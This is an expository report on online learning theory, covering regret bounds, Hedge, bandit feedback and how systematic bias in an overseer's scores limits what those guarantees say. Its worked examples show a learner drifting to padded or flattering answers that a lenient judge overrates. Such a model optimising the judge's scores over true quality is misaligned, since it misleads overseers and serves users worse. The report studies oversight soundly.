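# Systematic overseer bias in regret guarantees

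## Online learning, regret and the overseer who supplies the loss

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies programs that keep learning while in use. Most machine learning separates training from use, but an online learner makes a decision, receives a score for it, adjusts slightly and repeats this for as long as it runs. The theory's central results are regret guarantees, which limit how far the learner's total score can fall behind that of the best fixed rule it could have followed from the start. Several of these guarantees hold for any sequence of scores. But they cover only the scores the learner receives, and the human judge who produces those scores, or a model standing in for one, may err in the same direction again and again. Such errors are called systematic overseer bias, and the question is how useful a regret guarantee is when the scores contain them.

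### Rounds, policies and regret

Each round has four steps. A situation arrives, such as a customer's question to a help desk. The learner takes an action, here sending an answer. It receives a loss from 0 (nothing wrong) to 1 (as bad as possible). Then it updates whatever it uses to choose actions. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, represents the simplest version as a table with a row for each action and a column for each round. The learner picks a row, and its loss is the entry in the current column. Some writers use rewards instead of losses, and subtracting either from 1 gives the other.

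The theory makes few assumptions about where the numbers in the table come from. They may be random draws from a fixed distribution or follow no pattern at all. The literature speaks of an "adversary" who sets the losses because the guarantees must hold in the worst case, but *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) points out that this adversary need not be malicious.

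A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action. The help desk might have three: answer in one line, answer at length, or ask a clarifying question first. "One line for billing, at length for everything else" would be a fourth. The comparator is the fixed policy against which we measure the learner, and we may choose it in hindsight, with the whole sequence of losses in view. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the comparator's total loss over the same rounds. When nobody names a comparator, the best policy in the set is meant:

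Regret after T rounds = (learner's total loss) − (lowest total loss of any single policy in the set)

Regret is only a subtraction, though the word sounds psychological. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 compared each choice with the best one available. Savage disliked the name because it seemed to him "charged with emotion".

If a learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, its average gap to the best policy shrinks towards zero. Orabona calls an algorithm with this property "no-regret". For example, if regret is never more than √T, it is at most 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and at most 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. If regret instead grows in proportion to T, say as 0.01 × T, the average gap stays at 0.01 however many rounds are played.

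A learner can have low regret and still have high loss. If all three help-desk policies are poor, a learner with zero regret does only as well as the best of them. The guarantee is relative to the set of policies and, more importantly for this report, to the losses used to compute regret.

### The Hedge algorithm

The obvious strategy of copying whichever policy has the lowest total loss so far can fail badly. Orabona gives an example in which the learner picks a number between −1 and 1 each round. The losses swing back and forth so that the number with the lowest total loss so far is always the wrong choice for the next round. The copying strategy loses almost 1 per round, while a player who always picks 0 loses nothing.

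No deterministic strategy for choosing among policies can guarantee low regret against an arbitrary sequence of losses. Suppose there are two policies, and an adversary can predict which one the learner will follow. Each round, the adversary gives that policy a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. After T rounds the learner has lost T, but the two policies' losses sum to T, so one of them has lost at most T/2 and the learner's regret is at least T/2. The learner can avoid this by choosing at random, provided the adversary cannot foresee the draws, even if it knows the probabilities.

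Hedge, also known as exponential weights, is the standard way to set those probabilities. Every policy starts with the same weight. After each round, the algorithm multiplies each policy's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the loss is what that policy would have incurred in the round and η is a fixed learning rate. In the next round, the learner follows each policy with probability equal to its share of the total weight.

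In the help desk example with η = 0.5, each of the three policies starts with probability one third. In the first round the overseer, meaning whoever scores the answers, reports loss 0 for the one-line answer, 0.5 for the long answer and 1 for the clarifying question. The multipliers are 1, 0.78 and 0.61, and dividing each by their sum, 2.39, gives new probabilities of 42%, 33% and 25%. In the second round the question is complicated and the losses are 0.8, 0 and 0.4. The running totals are now 0.8, 0.5 and 1.4, which give weights of 0.67, 0.78 and 0.50 and probabilities of 34%, 40% and 26%, so the long answer is now the most likely choice.

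| Policy | Loss, round 1 | Probability after round 1 | Loss, round 2 | Probability after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 0 | 42% | 0.8 | 34% |
| At length | 0.5 | 33% | 0 | 40% |
| Clarifying question | 1 | 25% | 0.4 | 26% |

The learner's expected loss was 0.5 in the first round and about 0.44 in the second, for a total of about 0.94. The best single policy over the two rounds, answering at length, had a total loss of 0.5, so the expected regret so far is about 0.44. The procedure shifts probability from policies with high losses to policies with low losses, without inspecting the answers. A policy that loses probability early can regain it if its later losses are low enough.

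The guarantee is this. Take N policies, any sequence of losses between 0 and 1, and T rounds, and set η = √(8 ln N / T). Then

Hedge's expected regret ≤ √((T ln N) / 2)

where the expectation is over the learner's own random draws. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits the bound in this form to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. For the help desk, η = 0.5 is about right for 35 rounds, and the bound is then 4.4, an average of 0.13 per round, which is not impressive. With a thousand policies and 10,000 rounds the bound is 186, or less than 0.02 per round. With a million policies it rises only to 263, because N enters through its logarithm. A very large set of candidates is cheap to learn from.

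The proof is short, and it is worth following because every loss in it is a loss that the algorithm received. Let W be the sum of all the weights, which starts at N. If the learner's expected loss in some round is m, then that round multiplies W by at most e^(−ηm + η²/8); this is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality about averages of bounded quantities. So a learner that loses a lot must see W shrink a lot. After T rounds the logarithm of W is at most ln N − η × (learner's expected total loss) + η²T/8. On the other side, W is at least as large as any single weight in it, and the best policy's weight is e^(−η × its total loss). Combining the two limits on W and dividing by η gives

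learner's expected total loss − best policy's total loss ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

Lowering the learning rate η increases the first term, because the weights take longer to move, and raising it increases the second, because the weights fluctuate more. The guarantee uses the η that makes the two terms equal, and the bound is their sum. Seldin sets this version as an exercise, after a cruder argument that gives a bound twice as large.

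*On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that √(T ln N) is the best regret rate any algorithm can achieve against arbitrary losses, but that this rate is often pessimistic. When the losses are well-behaved, even an algorithm that just follows whichever expert has the lowest loss so far can have regret that stops growing.

### Gradient descent and neural networks

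Hedge keeps a separate weight for each policy, which is impractical when the policies are the possible settings of a model with billions of parameters. Practitioners train such models with some variant of gradient descent, which computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves the parameters a small step the other way. The online version has a similar square-root guarantee. Suppose each round's loss is a convex function of the parameters (bowl-shaped, so that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph), its slope never exceeds L, and no two permitted settings are more than D apart. Then Orabona's theorem gives a regret of at most D × L × √T with a suitable step size. He also shows that this bound is the best possible up to a constant factor.

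The proof depends on convexity because it replaces each loss with a straight-line approximation that never exceeds it, and only a convex function is sure to have one at every point. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not apply, and nobody has proved a comparable bound for the networks in use today. Arguments that rely on continued online training of such networks, including the low-stakes argument in AI alignment, therefore rest on the plausible hope that a similar bound holds. Granting this does little harm to the rest of the discussion, because the problem with biased overseers arises even for Hedge, where the guarantee is a theorem.

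### Seeing every loss, or only one

The update above used the losses of all three policies, including the two that the learner did not follow. Seldin calls this full information and gives the example of an investor, who can see the next day's price of every share and work out how any other portfolio would have done. A doctor, by contrast, sees only the outcome of the treatment the patient received, not what the other treatments would have done. This is called bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. In his foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi gives another case, a spam filter that receives user feedback only on the mail it let through.

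A person who grades an assistant's answers usually gives bandit feedback, because only the one answer given gets a grade. The grader may instead compare two answers and name the better one, which Seldin calls dueling feedback. He notes that people are much better at relative judgments than at absolute ones.

A learner with bandit feedback can still run Hedge by dividing the loss it received by the probability with which it took that action, and entering 0 for every other action. Suppose it took an action with probability 0.25 and the loss was 0.5. It records 2 for that action. Three times in four it would have taken another action and recorded 0 for this one, so the average record is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which equals the true loss. The estimates are correct on average but vary widely, which increases regret. For K possible actions, N policies and T rounds, the algorithm that Seldin presents under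 the name EXP4 has expected regret of at most √(2KT ln N). With ten actions, a thousand policies and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 1,175, compared with 186 with full information. Partial feedback slows learning but doesn't change its target, and the average regret per round still goes to zero because the bound grows with the square root of T.

### Who reports the loss

In the textbook setting, the losses are given as entries in a table. This is reasonable for a stock portfolio, where the market determines them. For the quality of an answer, a summary or a piece of code, the loss has to come from an overseer, who may be a person, a group of people, or a model that assesses the learner's output. *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes such a scheme. In each round the learner receives a text, produces another, and earns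 a payoff between −1 and 1, which is the score that a designated human overseer, called Hugh, gives to the answer. Hugh scores only a random sample of the answers so that he can spend far more effort on each one, and he may consult the learner on sub-questions while he deliberates. According to Arbital, the success of the scheme depends mostly on how the overseer behaves.

When an overseer supplies the loss for each action, "the loss" can mean three things, and the rest of the argument depends on distinguishing them.

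- The true loss is how bad the action is by the standard that the designers care about.
- The judged loss is the average loss that the overseer would report for that action in that situation if asked many times.
- The reported loss is the single number that the overseer hands over on one occasion.

Suppose the help desk tells a customer, fluently but wrongly, that she may return an opened product. The designers care about correct information, so the answer has a true loss of 0.9. The overseer does not know the returns policy and likes the tone. Asked on different days, he reports losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and so on, which average 0.2. This average is the judged loss, and the scatter of his reports around it is noise. The gap of 0.7 between the judged loss and the true loss is overseer bias, which stays the same however often anyone asks him.

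Noise is fairly harmless. If the situations do not depend on what the learner does, and the scatter in each report is independent of the learner's random draw, then the learner's total reported loss, averaged over the scatter, equals its total judged loss. The comparator looks slightly better than it is, because the policy with the lowest reported total has usually had some luck with the reports. In Seldin's example, every loss is a fair coin flip, so all actions are equally good, yet the learner's expected regret against the luckiest action is about √((T ln K)/2). Removing the comparator's luck can only lower expected regret. So a bound on expected regret in reported losses is also a bound on judged regret, the learner's total judged loss minus that of the best policy by judged loss. With enough rounds, Hedge does about as well as the policy that the overseer would on average score best.

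The true loss appears in neither the update nor the proof. The update's multipliers are powers of e with the reported losses in the exponent, the total weight W shrinks according to reported losses, and the best policy in the last line of the proof is the one with the smallest total reported loss. The help desk's records give the wrong answer about returns a loss of 0.1 or 0.3, not its true loss of 0.9. The theorem holds for any losses between 0 and 1, so it holds for this overseer's reports exactly as it would for a perfect overseer's, but it bounds regret only in terms of reported loss.

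## What counts as bias, and which biases change what is learned

Overseer bias, written b, is judged loss minus true loss, so it is negative where the overseer is too lenient and positive where he is too harsh. For the help-desk answer about returns, b is −0.7. Hedge's guarantee covers only the losses it receives, so it does not rule out harm from bias. Some small biases make the learner settle on the wrong policy, while some large ones have no effect on what it ends up doing.

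### Noise, corrupted reports and changed standards

A single report is the sum of the true loss, the bias and the noise. Many researchers model human ratings the same way, with rewards in place of losses, though Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) criticise that model and propose a more general one in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*. Averaging repeated reports shrinks only the noise. If single reports scatter by about 0.2, the average of 100 independent reports scatters by about 0.02, and the average of 10,000 by 0.002. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that asking a person the same question many times overcomes noise, but the only way around a systematic error is to ask different questions.

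On many websites, people see earlier ratings before they give their own, so their ratings are not independent. Tang and Ho (2019), in *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback*, model two ways this could affect a rating. In the first, the chance of a positive rating depends on the item's quality and the average of its past ratings, for instance as a weighted average of the two. The running average still settles at the true quality, but more slowly, and a learner can still achieve sublinear regret (regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds). In the second, people also give the past more weight as ratings pile up. Suppose an item satisfies half its users, its first rating happened to be positive, and the second user counts that rating as heavily as her own experience. She gives a positive rating with probability 0.75. By the hundredth rating, a user's own experience counts for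 one part in a hundred. The average still converges, but to a value that depends on random early ratings, and more ratings cannot remove that error. The same item might end up at 0.3 or at 0.8. Tang and Ho prove that no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret from such ratings.

A single corrupted report matters less over time than a bias does. If the overseer once types 1 instead of 0, one policy's total stays off by 1, which is 0.0001 per round over 10,000 rounds. Theorists who study corruption usually cap the total size of the alterations at a budget C, and their regret bounds contain a term proportional to C. If C stays fixed while the number of rounds grows, the average harm per round approaches zero. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* that an error of size ζ in each of K rounds amounts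 to a budget of Kζ. A bias is in this sense a corruption that recurs every round, so its budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

The designers may also change their minds. Suppose the shop starts accepting opened products in June. The answer "yes, you can return it" has a true loss of 0.9 in May and of nearly 0 in July. An overseer who scores it accordingly makes no error in either month, but one who keeps applying the May rule is biased from June onwards. Even with accurate scores, a fixed comparator is a problem because no single policy is best throughout. The usual remedy is dynamic regret, which compares the learner with a comparator that may switch policies. *Optimal Tracking in Prediction with Expert Advice* (Gokcesu and Kozat, 2022) gives a version of Hedge that achieves the best possible worst-case rate for dynamic regret. This rate grows with the square root of one plus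 the number of switches, so three changes of standard roughly double the regret.

### The plain and the padded policy

Suppose the help desk now has only two policies, and the overseer mistakes length for thoroughness. The plain policy only answers the question. The padded policy surrounds the answer with pleasantries and general advice, which customers find tiresome and which sometimes hide the part they need.

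| Policy | True loss | Judged loss | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Padded | 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.12 |

With two policies and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's bound keeps the learner's judged regret below √(10,000 × ln 2 / 2), or about 59. The overseer scores the padded policy as better, so each round in which the learner follows the plain policy adds 0.07 to judged regret. The learner can therefore follow the plain policy in at most about 840 rounds on average. In the other 9,160 or more, it follows the padded policy and loses 0.10 more per round, by the true standard, than it would with the plain policy. True regret is therefore between about 916 and 1,000.

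If the reports carry no noise, we can calculate that Hedge, with the theorem's learning rate of about 0.024, follows the plain policy in about 420 rounds and has a true regret of about 958. Over a longer run, average true regret settles at 0.10 per round. This is the bias floor, the part of true regret per round that remains however long the learner trains on the same judge.

A better optimiser makes matters slightly worse. With a learning rate of 1 and noiseless reports, Hedge gives up the plain policy after about ten rounds' worth of use, and its true regret is 999. A learner that ignored the scores and chose by coin toss every round would have a true regret of only 500. Its judged regret would be 350, so anyone who monitored the system through the overseer's scores would think it worse than Hedge.

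### Offsets that cancel

Suppose the overseer is in a bad mood on Mondays and adds 0.15 to every loss. On a Monday, the plain answer would get a loss of 0.40 instead of 0.25 and the padded one 0.33 instead of 0.18, so the difference is still 0.07. Hedge multiplies both weights by the same extra factor, e^(−η × 0.15), so each policy's share of the total weight is the same as it would be without the bias. Regret is also unaffected, because the two totals it compares rise by the same amount. Gokcesu and Kozat call a guarantee with this property "translation-free", and their analysis uses only the differences between losses in the same round.

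The offset may differ from one situation to another without doing any harm. An overseer may be strict about billing questions and generous about everything else, provided that he is equally strict with every possible answer to the same billing question. All that matters is the difference in bias between actions in the same situation:

judged gap between two actions = true gap + difference in their biases

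Comparing the padded policy with the plain one gives 0.10 + (−0.12 − 0.05) = −0.07. Neither bias is larger than 0.12 in size, but together they shift the comparison by 0.17, more than the true gap of 0.10.

An offset that applies to only some of the actions does not cancel. *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud, 2022) studies evaluations whose bias depends on a sensitive attribute of the chosen action, such as a candidate's group. The learner knows that an action's true value is a weighted sum of known features, so it can estimate the bias and correct for it. Even so, ignoring constants and logarithms, worst-case regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of the usual √T, which after a million rounds is 10,000 instead of 1,000. Without some such knowledge of how the bias works, the learner cannot correct for it.

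Sometimes the learner can make unequal offsets nearly equal by its own choices. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) considers a hiring committee that prefers people like its own members. Those it hires join the committee, so its preferences shift with its past decisions, while the candidates' real value stays fixed. In the simplest version, a group's apparent value is its real value multiplied by its share of past hires. If two groups have real values of 0.6 and 0.4 and equal shares, they appear to be worth 0.30 and 0.20, which is the right order. Once the weaker group makes up 70% of the committee, it appears to be worth 0.28 and the stronger group 0.18. Each hire from the weaker group then makes the next one more likely.

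Faw and colleagues prove that UCB, a standard algorithm that always tries the option that could still plausibly be best, has linear regret on an example with two groups. In their simulations with values of 0.4 and 0.6, UCB and two variants of Hedge often spent most of 20,000 rounds on the worse group, sometimes even when the initial bias favoured the better one. Their remedy is to choose all remaining groups equally often and drop a group only when its average is clearly lower than another's. Nearly equal shares give nearly equal multipliers, so the learner ranks the groups correctly even though it never sees a real value. This increases regret by a factor that grows with the number of groups, and some such increase is unavoidable even for a learner that knows the exact form of the bias. The method works because the same rule links share to favour for every group. If the committee favoured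 one group more than another at equal shares, choosing them equally often would not remove that difference.

### Biases that slow learning without changing its target

Suppose the overseer likes padding a little less and gives the padded policy a judged loss of 0.28. He is still too lenient towards it and too harsh on the plain policy, but the plain policy now ranks first, with a judged loss of 0.25. Each padded round adds 0.03 to judged regret and 0.10 to true regret, so a judged regret of at most 59 means a true regret of at most about 196. Both bounds grow with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average true regret goes to zero.

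The general condition compares the bias on an action with how bad the action is. Take any situation, and let g be an action's true gap, meaning its true loss minus that of the best action available. Suppose the bias on each action is at most c × g in either direction, where c is some fraction below 1. The best action has a gap of zero, so the condition requires the overseer to score it correctly. For every other action,

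judged gap = g + b ≥ g − c × g = (1 − c) × g

The best action therefore also ranks first by judged loss. Now suppose that some policy in the set takes the best action in every situation. It is then the comparator for both kinds of regret. Adding up g over the learner's actions gives true regret, and adding up the judged gaps gives judged regret. Hence

true regret ≤ judged regret / (1 − c)

Because shared offsets cancel, we can subtract the same amount from every action's bias before applying the condition. In the milder example, subtracting the offset of 0.05 leaves a bias of 0 on the plain policy and −0.07 on the padded one, whose true gap is 0.10. So c is 0.7 and the factor 1/(1 − c) is about 3.3, as in the direct calculation. In the original example, the padded policy's remaining bias is −0.17, which is 1.7 times its gap, so the condition fails.

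Such a bias leaves no floor under average true regret, but it can make learning very slow. To guarantee an average true regret of 0.01 in the two-policy example, Hedge needs about 3,500 rounds with an unbiased overseer and about 38,500 with c = 0.7. If the padded policy's judged loss is 0.251, c is 0.99 and Hedge needs about 35 million rounds. The number of rounds grows with the square of 1/(1 − c), so a deployed system might never run for long enough.

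Ji and colleagues describe a rater who always ranks answers correctly but still slows learning. On a scale from 0 to 1, his average rating is the square of the true reward, so an answer worth 0.9 receives 0.81 and one worth 0.1 receives 0.01. He barely distinguishes a slightly useful answer from a useless one. With n ratings per answer, a learner can detect rating differences of roughly 1/√n, which near the bottom of the scale correspond to differences in true reward of about 1/n^(1/4). After 10,000 ratings per answer, the error could still be about 0.1, compared with 0.01 for an unbiased rater, ignoring constants.

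The condition is stricter than it needs to be in one direction, because an overseer who exaggerates the faults of a bad action only widens the judged gap between it and the best action, which makes the best action easier to find. Bias does harm when the overseer is too lenient towards bad actions or too harsh towards the best one. A simpler sufficient test uses only the overseer's largest error. If he is never off by more than 0.04, he cannot reverse the order of two actions whose true losses differ by more than 0.08.

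Whether the policy set contains a policy that is always right also matters. If the best policy falls short of the best action by an average of s per round, the overseer may also misjudge the comparator, and repeating the calculation adds a term of up to 2cs/(1 − c) to true regret per round. With c = 0.5 and s = 0.01, up to 0.02 of regret per round may remain however many rounds are played. A large set of rich policies makes s small and loosens Hedge's bound only slightly.

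### When the error is in the learner's model

Linear bandits, a standard model of learning by trial, involve very similar mathematics. Each action has d known features, and the learner assumes that an action's reward is a weighted sum of them and estimates the weights from the rewards it receives. This assumption is rarely exactly true. If the best weighted sum is wrong by up to ε for each action, regret can contain a term proportional to ε × T, which no algorithm can avoid in general.

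*No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (Liu, Yin and Wang, 2023) replaces this uniform limit with a gap-adjusted one. The model may err on each action by at most a fraction ρ of that action's gap to the best, so it must be accurate about near-optimal actions but may be badly wrong about poor ones. Under this condition, the model's best action is also the true best action. The step from the model's gap to the true gap is the same as above, with ρ in place of c, and gives a factor of 1/(1 − ρ). The paper also defines a weaker condition that allows the whole model to be shifted up or down by a constant.

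The tolerance is much smaller in linear bandits than for Hedge, where any c below 1 leaves no floor. A linear learner uses what it sees of one action to predict the others, so an error on a bad action can distort its estimate of a good one. Hedge keeps a separate total for each policy, so an error in one total does not affect the others. The 2023 proof for linear bandits requires ρ to be below roughly 1/(d√(log T)), a limit that shrinks as the run gets longer. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, removed the dependence on T with an algorithm that discards poor actions in phases, and need ρ to be of order 1/√d. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024), which treats the same condition independently, requires ρ to be at most 1/(64√d), or 0.0016 with 100 features. The 2023 paper conjectures that some algorithm could handle any ρ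 below 1.

Zhang and colleagues obtain a related threshold by comparing the model's error with the smallest gap Δ between the best action and any other. Learning is efficient if and only if the error is below about Δ/√d.

In all of these results, the feedback is the true reward plus noise, and the error lies in the learner's assumption that rewards are linear, not in a biased judge. A learner with a manageable number of actions can avoid this error by dropping the assumption and keeping a separate average for each action, since those averages converge to the truth. Liu, Yin and Wang describe an earlier algorithm that does this when a test for linearity fails. With a biased overseer, separate averages converge to the judged losses, so the help desk would get a very precise estimate that padding is better. The arithmetic of gaps carries over from linear bandits, but the methods for fixing the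 learner's model do not help when the reports are wrong.

### Ratings or comparisons

Asking the overseer to compare two answers, instead of rating each one, removes some biases. If he is harsh on Mondays or strict about billing questions, he judges both answers more harshly by the same amount, so his choice is unaffected. In the standard model of such choices, Bradley-Terry-Luce, he picks the first answer with probability e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' rewards. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change this probability.

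Comparing two answers does not remove a bias that favours one of them. Suppose the overseer judges the loss of a plain answer to be 0.25 and that of a padded one to be 0.18. In this model he picks the padded answer 51.7% of the time, while an unbiased overseer would pick it 47.5% of the time. Both rates are so close to 50% that it would take a few thousand comparisons to be reasonably sure his preference is real. With enough comparisons, the learner will conclude that padding is better, just as it did from the ratings. Flattery has the same effect if the overseer enjoys it, because it is a feature of one answer and not of the occasion.

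Ji and colleagues analysed what comparisons add when they carry the same bias as ratings. They assumed a bias that preserves the order of the answers, since one that reverses it makes the best answer impossible to identify from any number of ratings. For two possible answers with rewards between 0 and 1, they calculated that finding the better one takes fewer samples with ratings than with comparisons whenever the variance of the ratings' noise is no more than 4, which is a lot of noise on that scale. So comparisons have no provable advantage when both are equally biased. This is unsurprising, because a comparison shows only which answer won, without the rough size of the difference that ratings give.

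From this they infer that, since preference-based training has done well in practice, human comparisons probably do contain less bias and uncertainty than human ratings. This is plausible, and several experiments on human judgment support it, but success in practice is only indirect evidence. Practitioners may prefer comparisons because they are easier to collect, and a method can succeed commercially while passing on the overseer's tastes, especially when the people who measure its success share those tastes.

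Learning can be hard even when the learner knows the bias. In *Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits*, Tang, Zhou and Huang (2025) study learners that receive only comparisons from evaluators whose backgrounds influence their choices. They begin with the case in which the learner knows each evaluator's bias, and find that even this requires a new method. A learner that knew the bias b in a rating could subtract it, but a comparison only identifies the winner and gives no number to correct.

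## How bias enters a regret bound as an additive term

A learner can have small judged regret but large true regret, as Hedge did with the plain and padded policies. Subtraction relates the two for any learner, set of policies and overseer.

### Splitting true regret into two sums

Let aₜ be the action that the learner takes in round t. Let pₜ be the action that the truly best policy, the one with the lowest total true loss, would have taken in the same situation. Write ℓ for true loss, j for judged loss and b for bias. Judged loss is true loss plus bias, so ℓ = j − b. With sums running over all T rounds, the definition of true regret is

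true regret = Σ [ℓ(aₜ) − ℓ(pₜ)]

Replacing each true loss by judged loss minus bias gives

true regret = Σ [j(aₜ) − b(aₜ) − j(pₜ) + b(pₜ)]

and collecting the judged losses in one sum and the biases in another gives

true regret = Σ [j(aₜ) − j(pₜ)] + Σ [b(pₜ) − b(aₜ)]

The first sum is the learner's judged regret against the truly best policy. The second adds up, over all rounds, the bias on that policy's action minus the bias on the learner's action. The equation holds exactly in every run.

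Two steps turn it into a bound. Judged regret proper compares the learner with the policy that has the lowest total judged loss. That total is no higher than the truly best policy's, so the first sum is at most the judged regret. Now suppose that the overseer's bias never exceeds β in size on any action. At worst he overstates the loss of the best policy's action by β and understates the loss of the learner's action by β, so each round adds at most 2β to the second sum. Hence

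true regret ≤ judged regret + 2βT

and for Hedge, which keeps expected judged regret below √((T ln N)/2),

expected true regret ≤ √((T ln N)/2) + 2βT

In a round where the help desk's learner follows the padded policy, the judged losses differ by 0.18 − 0.25 = −0.07 and the biases by 0.05 − (−0.12) = 0.17. These add up to 0.10, the padded policy's true disadvantage. Over all 10,000 rounds, Hedge follows the padded policy about 9,580 times, so the differences in judged loss total about −671 and the differences in bias about 1,629. Together they give the true regret of 958 calculated earlier.

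The bound is much looser than this. With β = 0.12, it is 59 + 2,400 = 2,459. An offset shared by both policies has no effect on the learner, so we can remove some of the slack by adding 0.035 to both judged losses. This changes the biases from +0.05 and −0.12 to +0.085 and −0.085, so β can be 0.085 and 2β is 0.17, which matches the exact difference. The bound falls to 1,759. In general, β need only be half the spread between the overseer's most and least favourable bias in any one situation. Most of the remaining slack comes from treating the judged part as 59 when it was −671. The bound must also hold when the overseer barely prefers the worse policy, in which case the judged part is close to zero and nearly all of the 2β per round can become true loss.

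### Why only one of the terms shrinks

Dividing the bound by T gives an average regret per round of at most √(ln N / (2T)) + 2β for Hedge. The first term falls as T grows because each round gives more evidence about which policy the overseer scores best. The second term stays the same because the overseer's reports, however many there are, carry no information about how far the judged losses are from the true ones.

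Learning theory makes a similar and much older distinction between two parts of a fitted model's excess error over the best possible predictor. Estimation error comes from choosing the wrong candidate model because the sample is finite, and it shrinks with more data. Approximation error is the gap between the best candidate and the best possible predictor, and more data does not reduce it. Hedge's term is a form of estimation error, while the bias term resembles approximation error in that it remains even with unlimited data.

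A larger set of candidates reduces approximation error and adds little to Hedge's regret bound. It does not cure overseer bias and may make it worse, because the overseer may overrate any policy that is added. Suppose the help desk adds a flattering policy with a true loss of 0.50 and a judged loss of 0.10. The learner moves from the padded policy to the flattering one, and its average true regret rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The plain policy is still the comparator, and the two parts of the regret are now −0.15 and 0.45.

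Regret compares the learner with the best policy in the set, so a regret bound includes the 2β from overseer bias but not approximation error. If that policy falls short of the best possible actions by an average of s per round, the learner's average shortfall against those actions is at most s + √(ln N / (2T)) + 2β. Enlarging the set can reduce s, but it slowly raises the middle term and either leaves 2β unchanged or increases it.

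### When bias becomes the larger term

Early in a run, Hedge's own term is the larger one. The two are equal when

√((T ln N)/2) = 2βT

Squaring both sides gives (T ln N)/2 = 4β²T², and dividing by T and rearranging gives

T = ln N / (8β²)

With a thousand policies, ln N is about 6.9, and the crossover comes after about 345 rounds if β is 0.05 and about 8,600 rounds if β is 0.01.

| Rounds | Hedge term, N = 1,000 | Bias term, β = 0.01 | Bias term, β = 0.05 |
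|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 59 | 20 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 186 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 588 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,858 | 20,000 | 100,000 |

Halving the bias quadruples the number of rounds before the crossover, because β enters as a square. The number of policies matters much less, and going from a thousand to a million only doubles the number of rounds. Under bandit feedback, the EXP4 bound of √(2KT ln N) puts the crossover at T = K ln N / (2β²), which is 4K times as long. With ten possible actions and a thousand policies, that is about 13,800 rounds for β = 0.05 and 345,000 for β = 0.01. The crossover comes later only because the learning term is larger, and the bias term is unchanged.

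The crossover mainly helps in deciding where to spend effort. With a thousand policies, β = 0.01 and 100,000 rounds of full information, the bound on average true regret is 0.006 + 0.020, or about 0.026. Doubling the number of rounds lowers it to 0.024, while halving the overseer's bias lowers it to 0.016.

The formula compares two worst-case limits, so it does not predict when a particular run will go wrong. For the plain and padded policies with β = 0.12, it gives six rounds, but Hedge needs about 670 rounds before it follows the padded policy three times out of four.

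### Which of the overseer's errors count

The constant β covers the overseer's bias on every action in every situation. The exact equation needs much less. Leaving the biases as they are gives the sharper bound

true regret ≤ judged regret + Σ b(pₜ) − Σ b(aₜ)

in which only two kinds of error do damage: harshness towards the actions of the truly best policy, and leniency towards the actions that the learner actually took. An overseer may be hopelessly wrong about everything else. Suppose he detests clarifying questions and gives them a judged loss of 0.90 when their true loss is 0.35. His bias of 0.55 makes 2β equal to 1.10, more than the largest regret possible in a single round, so the cruder bound becomes worthless. But the learner soon stops asking clarifying questions, and the best policy never asks them. The second sum still settles at 0.17 per round, just as it did without them.

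An overseer who is right on average can still be unsafe, because the learner moves towards actions with low judged losses, and the overseer's leniency can make an action's judged loss low. Suppose a question has a thousand possible answers. One has a true loss of 0.26, and the overseer scores it correctly. The other 999 all have a true loss of 0.30, with biases spread evenly between −0.05 and +0.05. The average bias is zero, yet about a hundred of the worse answers have judged losses below 0.26. The learner settles on one of these, probably with a judged loss of about 0.25 and so a bias of nearly −0.05, and incurs a regret of 0.04 per round.

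The learner's half of the sum is also easier to check than the best policy's. The learner's answers are on record, so someone could regrade a sample of them more carefully. Nobody knows which policy is best, and its answers may never have been written.

### The same term in three published theorems

Theorists studying quite different learning problems have arrived at a term of the same form. The closest match is in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026), where the agent receives comments in words and never sees a score. In the game Battleship, one of the paper's test cases, the agent fires at a square and reads a message about what it hit. The agent considers a set of hypotheses about the hidden situation, using a verifier and a reward mapping. The verifier gives each hypothesis a penalty between 0 and 1 for conflicting with a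 comment, and the reward mapping converts a hypothesis into a reward for every action. The mapping can be a language model acting as a judge.

The HELiX algorithm keeps every hypothesis whose total penalty is close to the lowest. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest reward under any of them. When the feedback is unbiased, so that the true hypothesis has the lowest expected penalty, HELiX's regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the hypotheses. With a squared-error penalty, the rate improves to √T.

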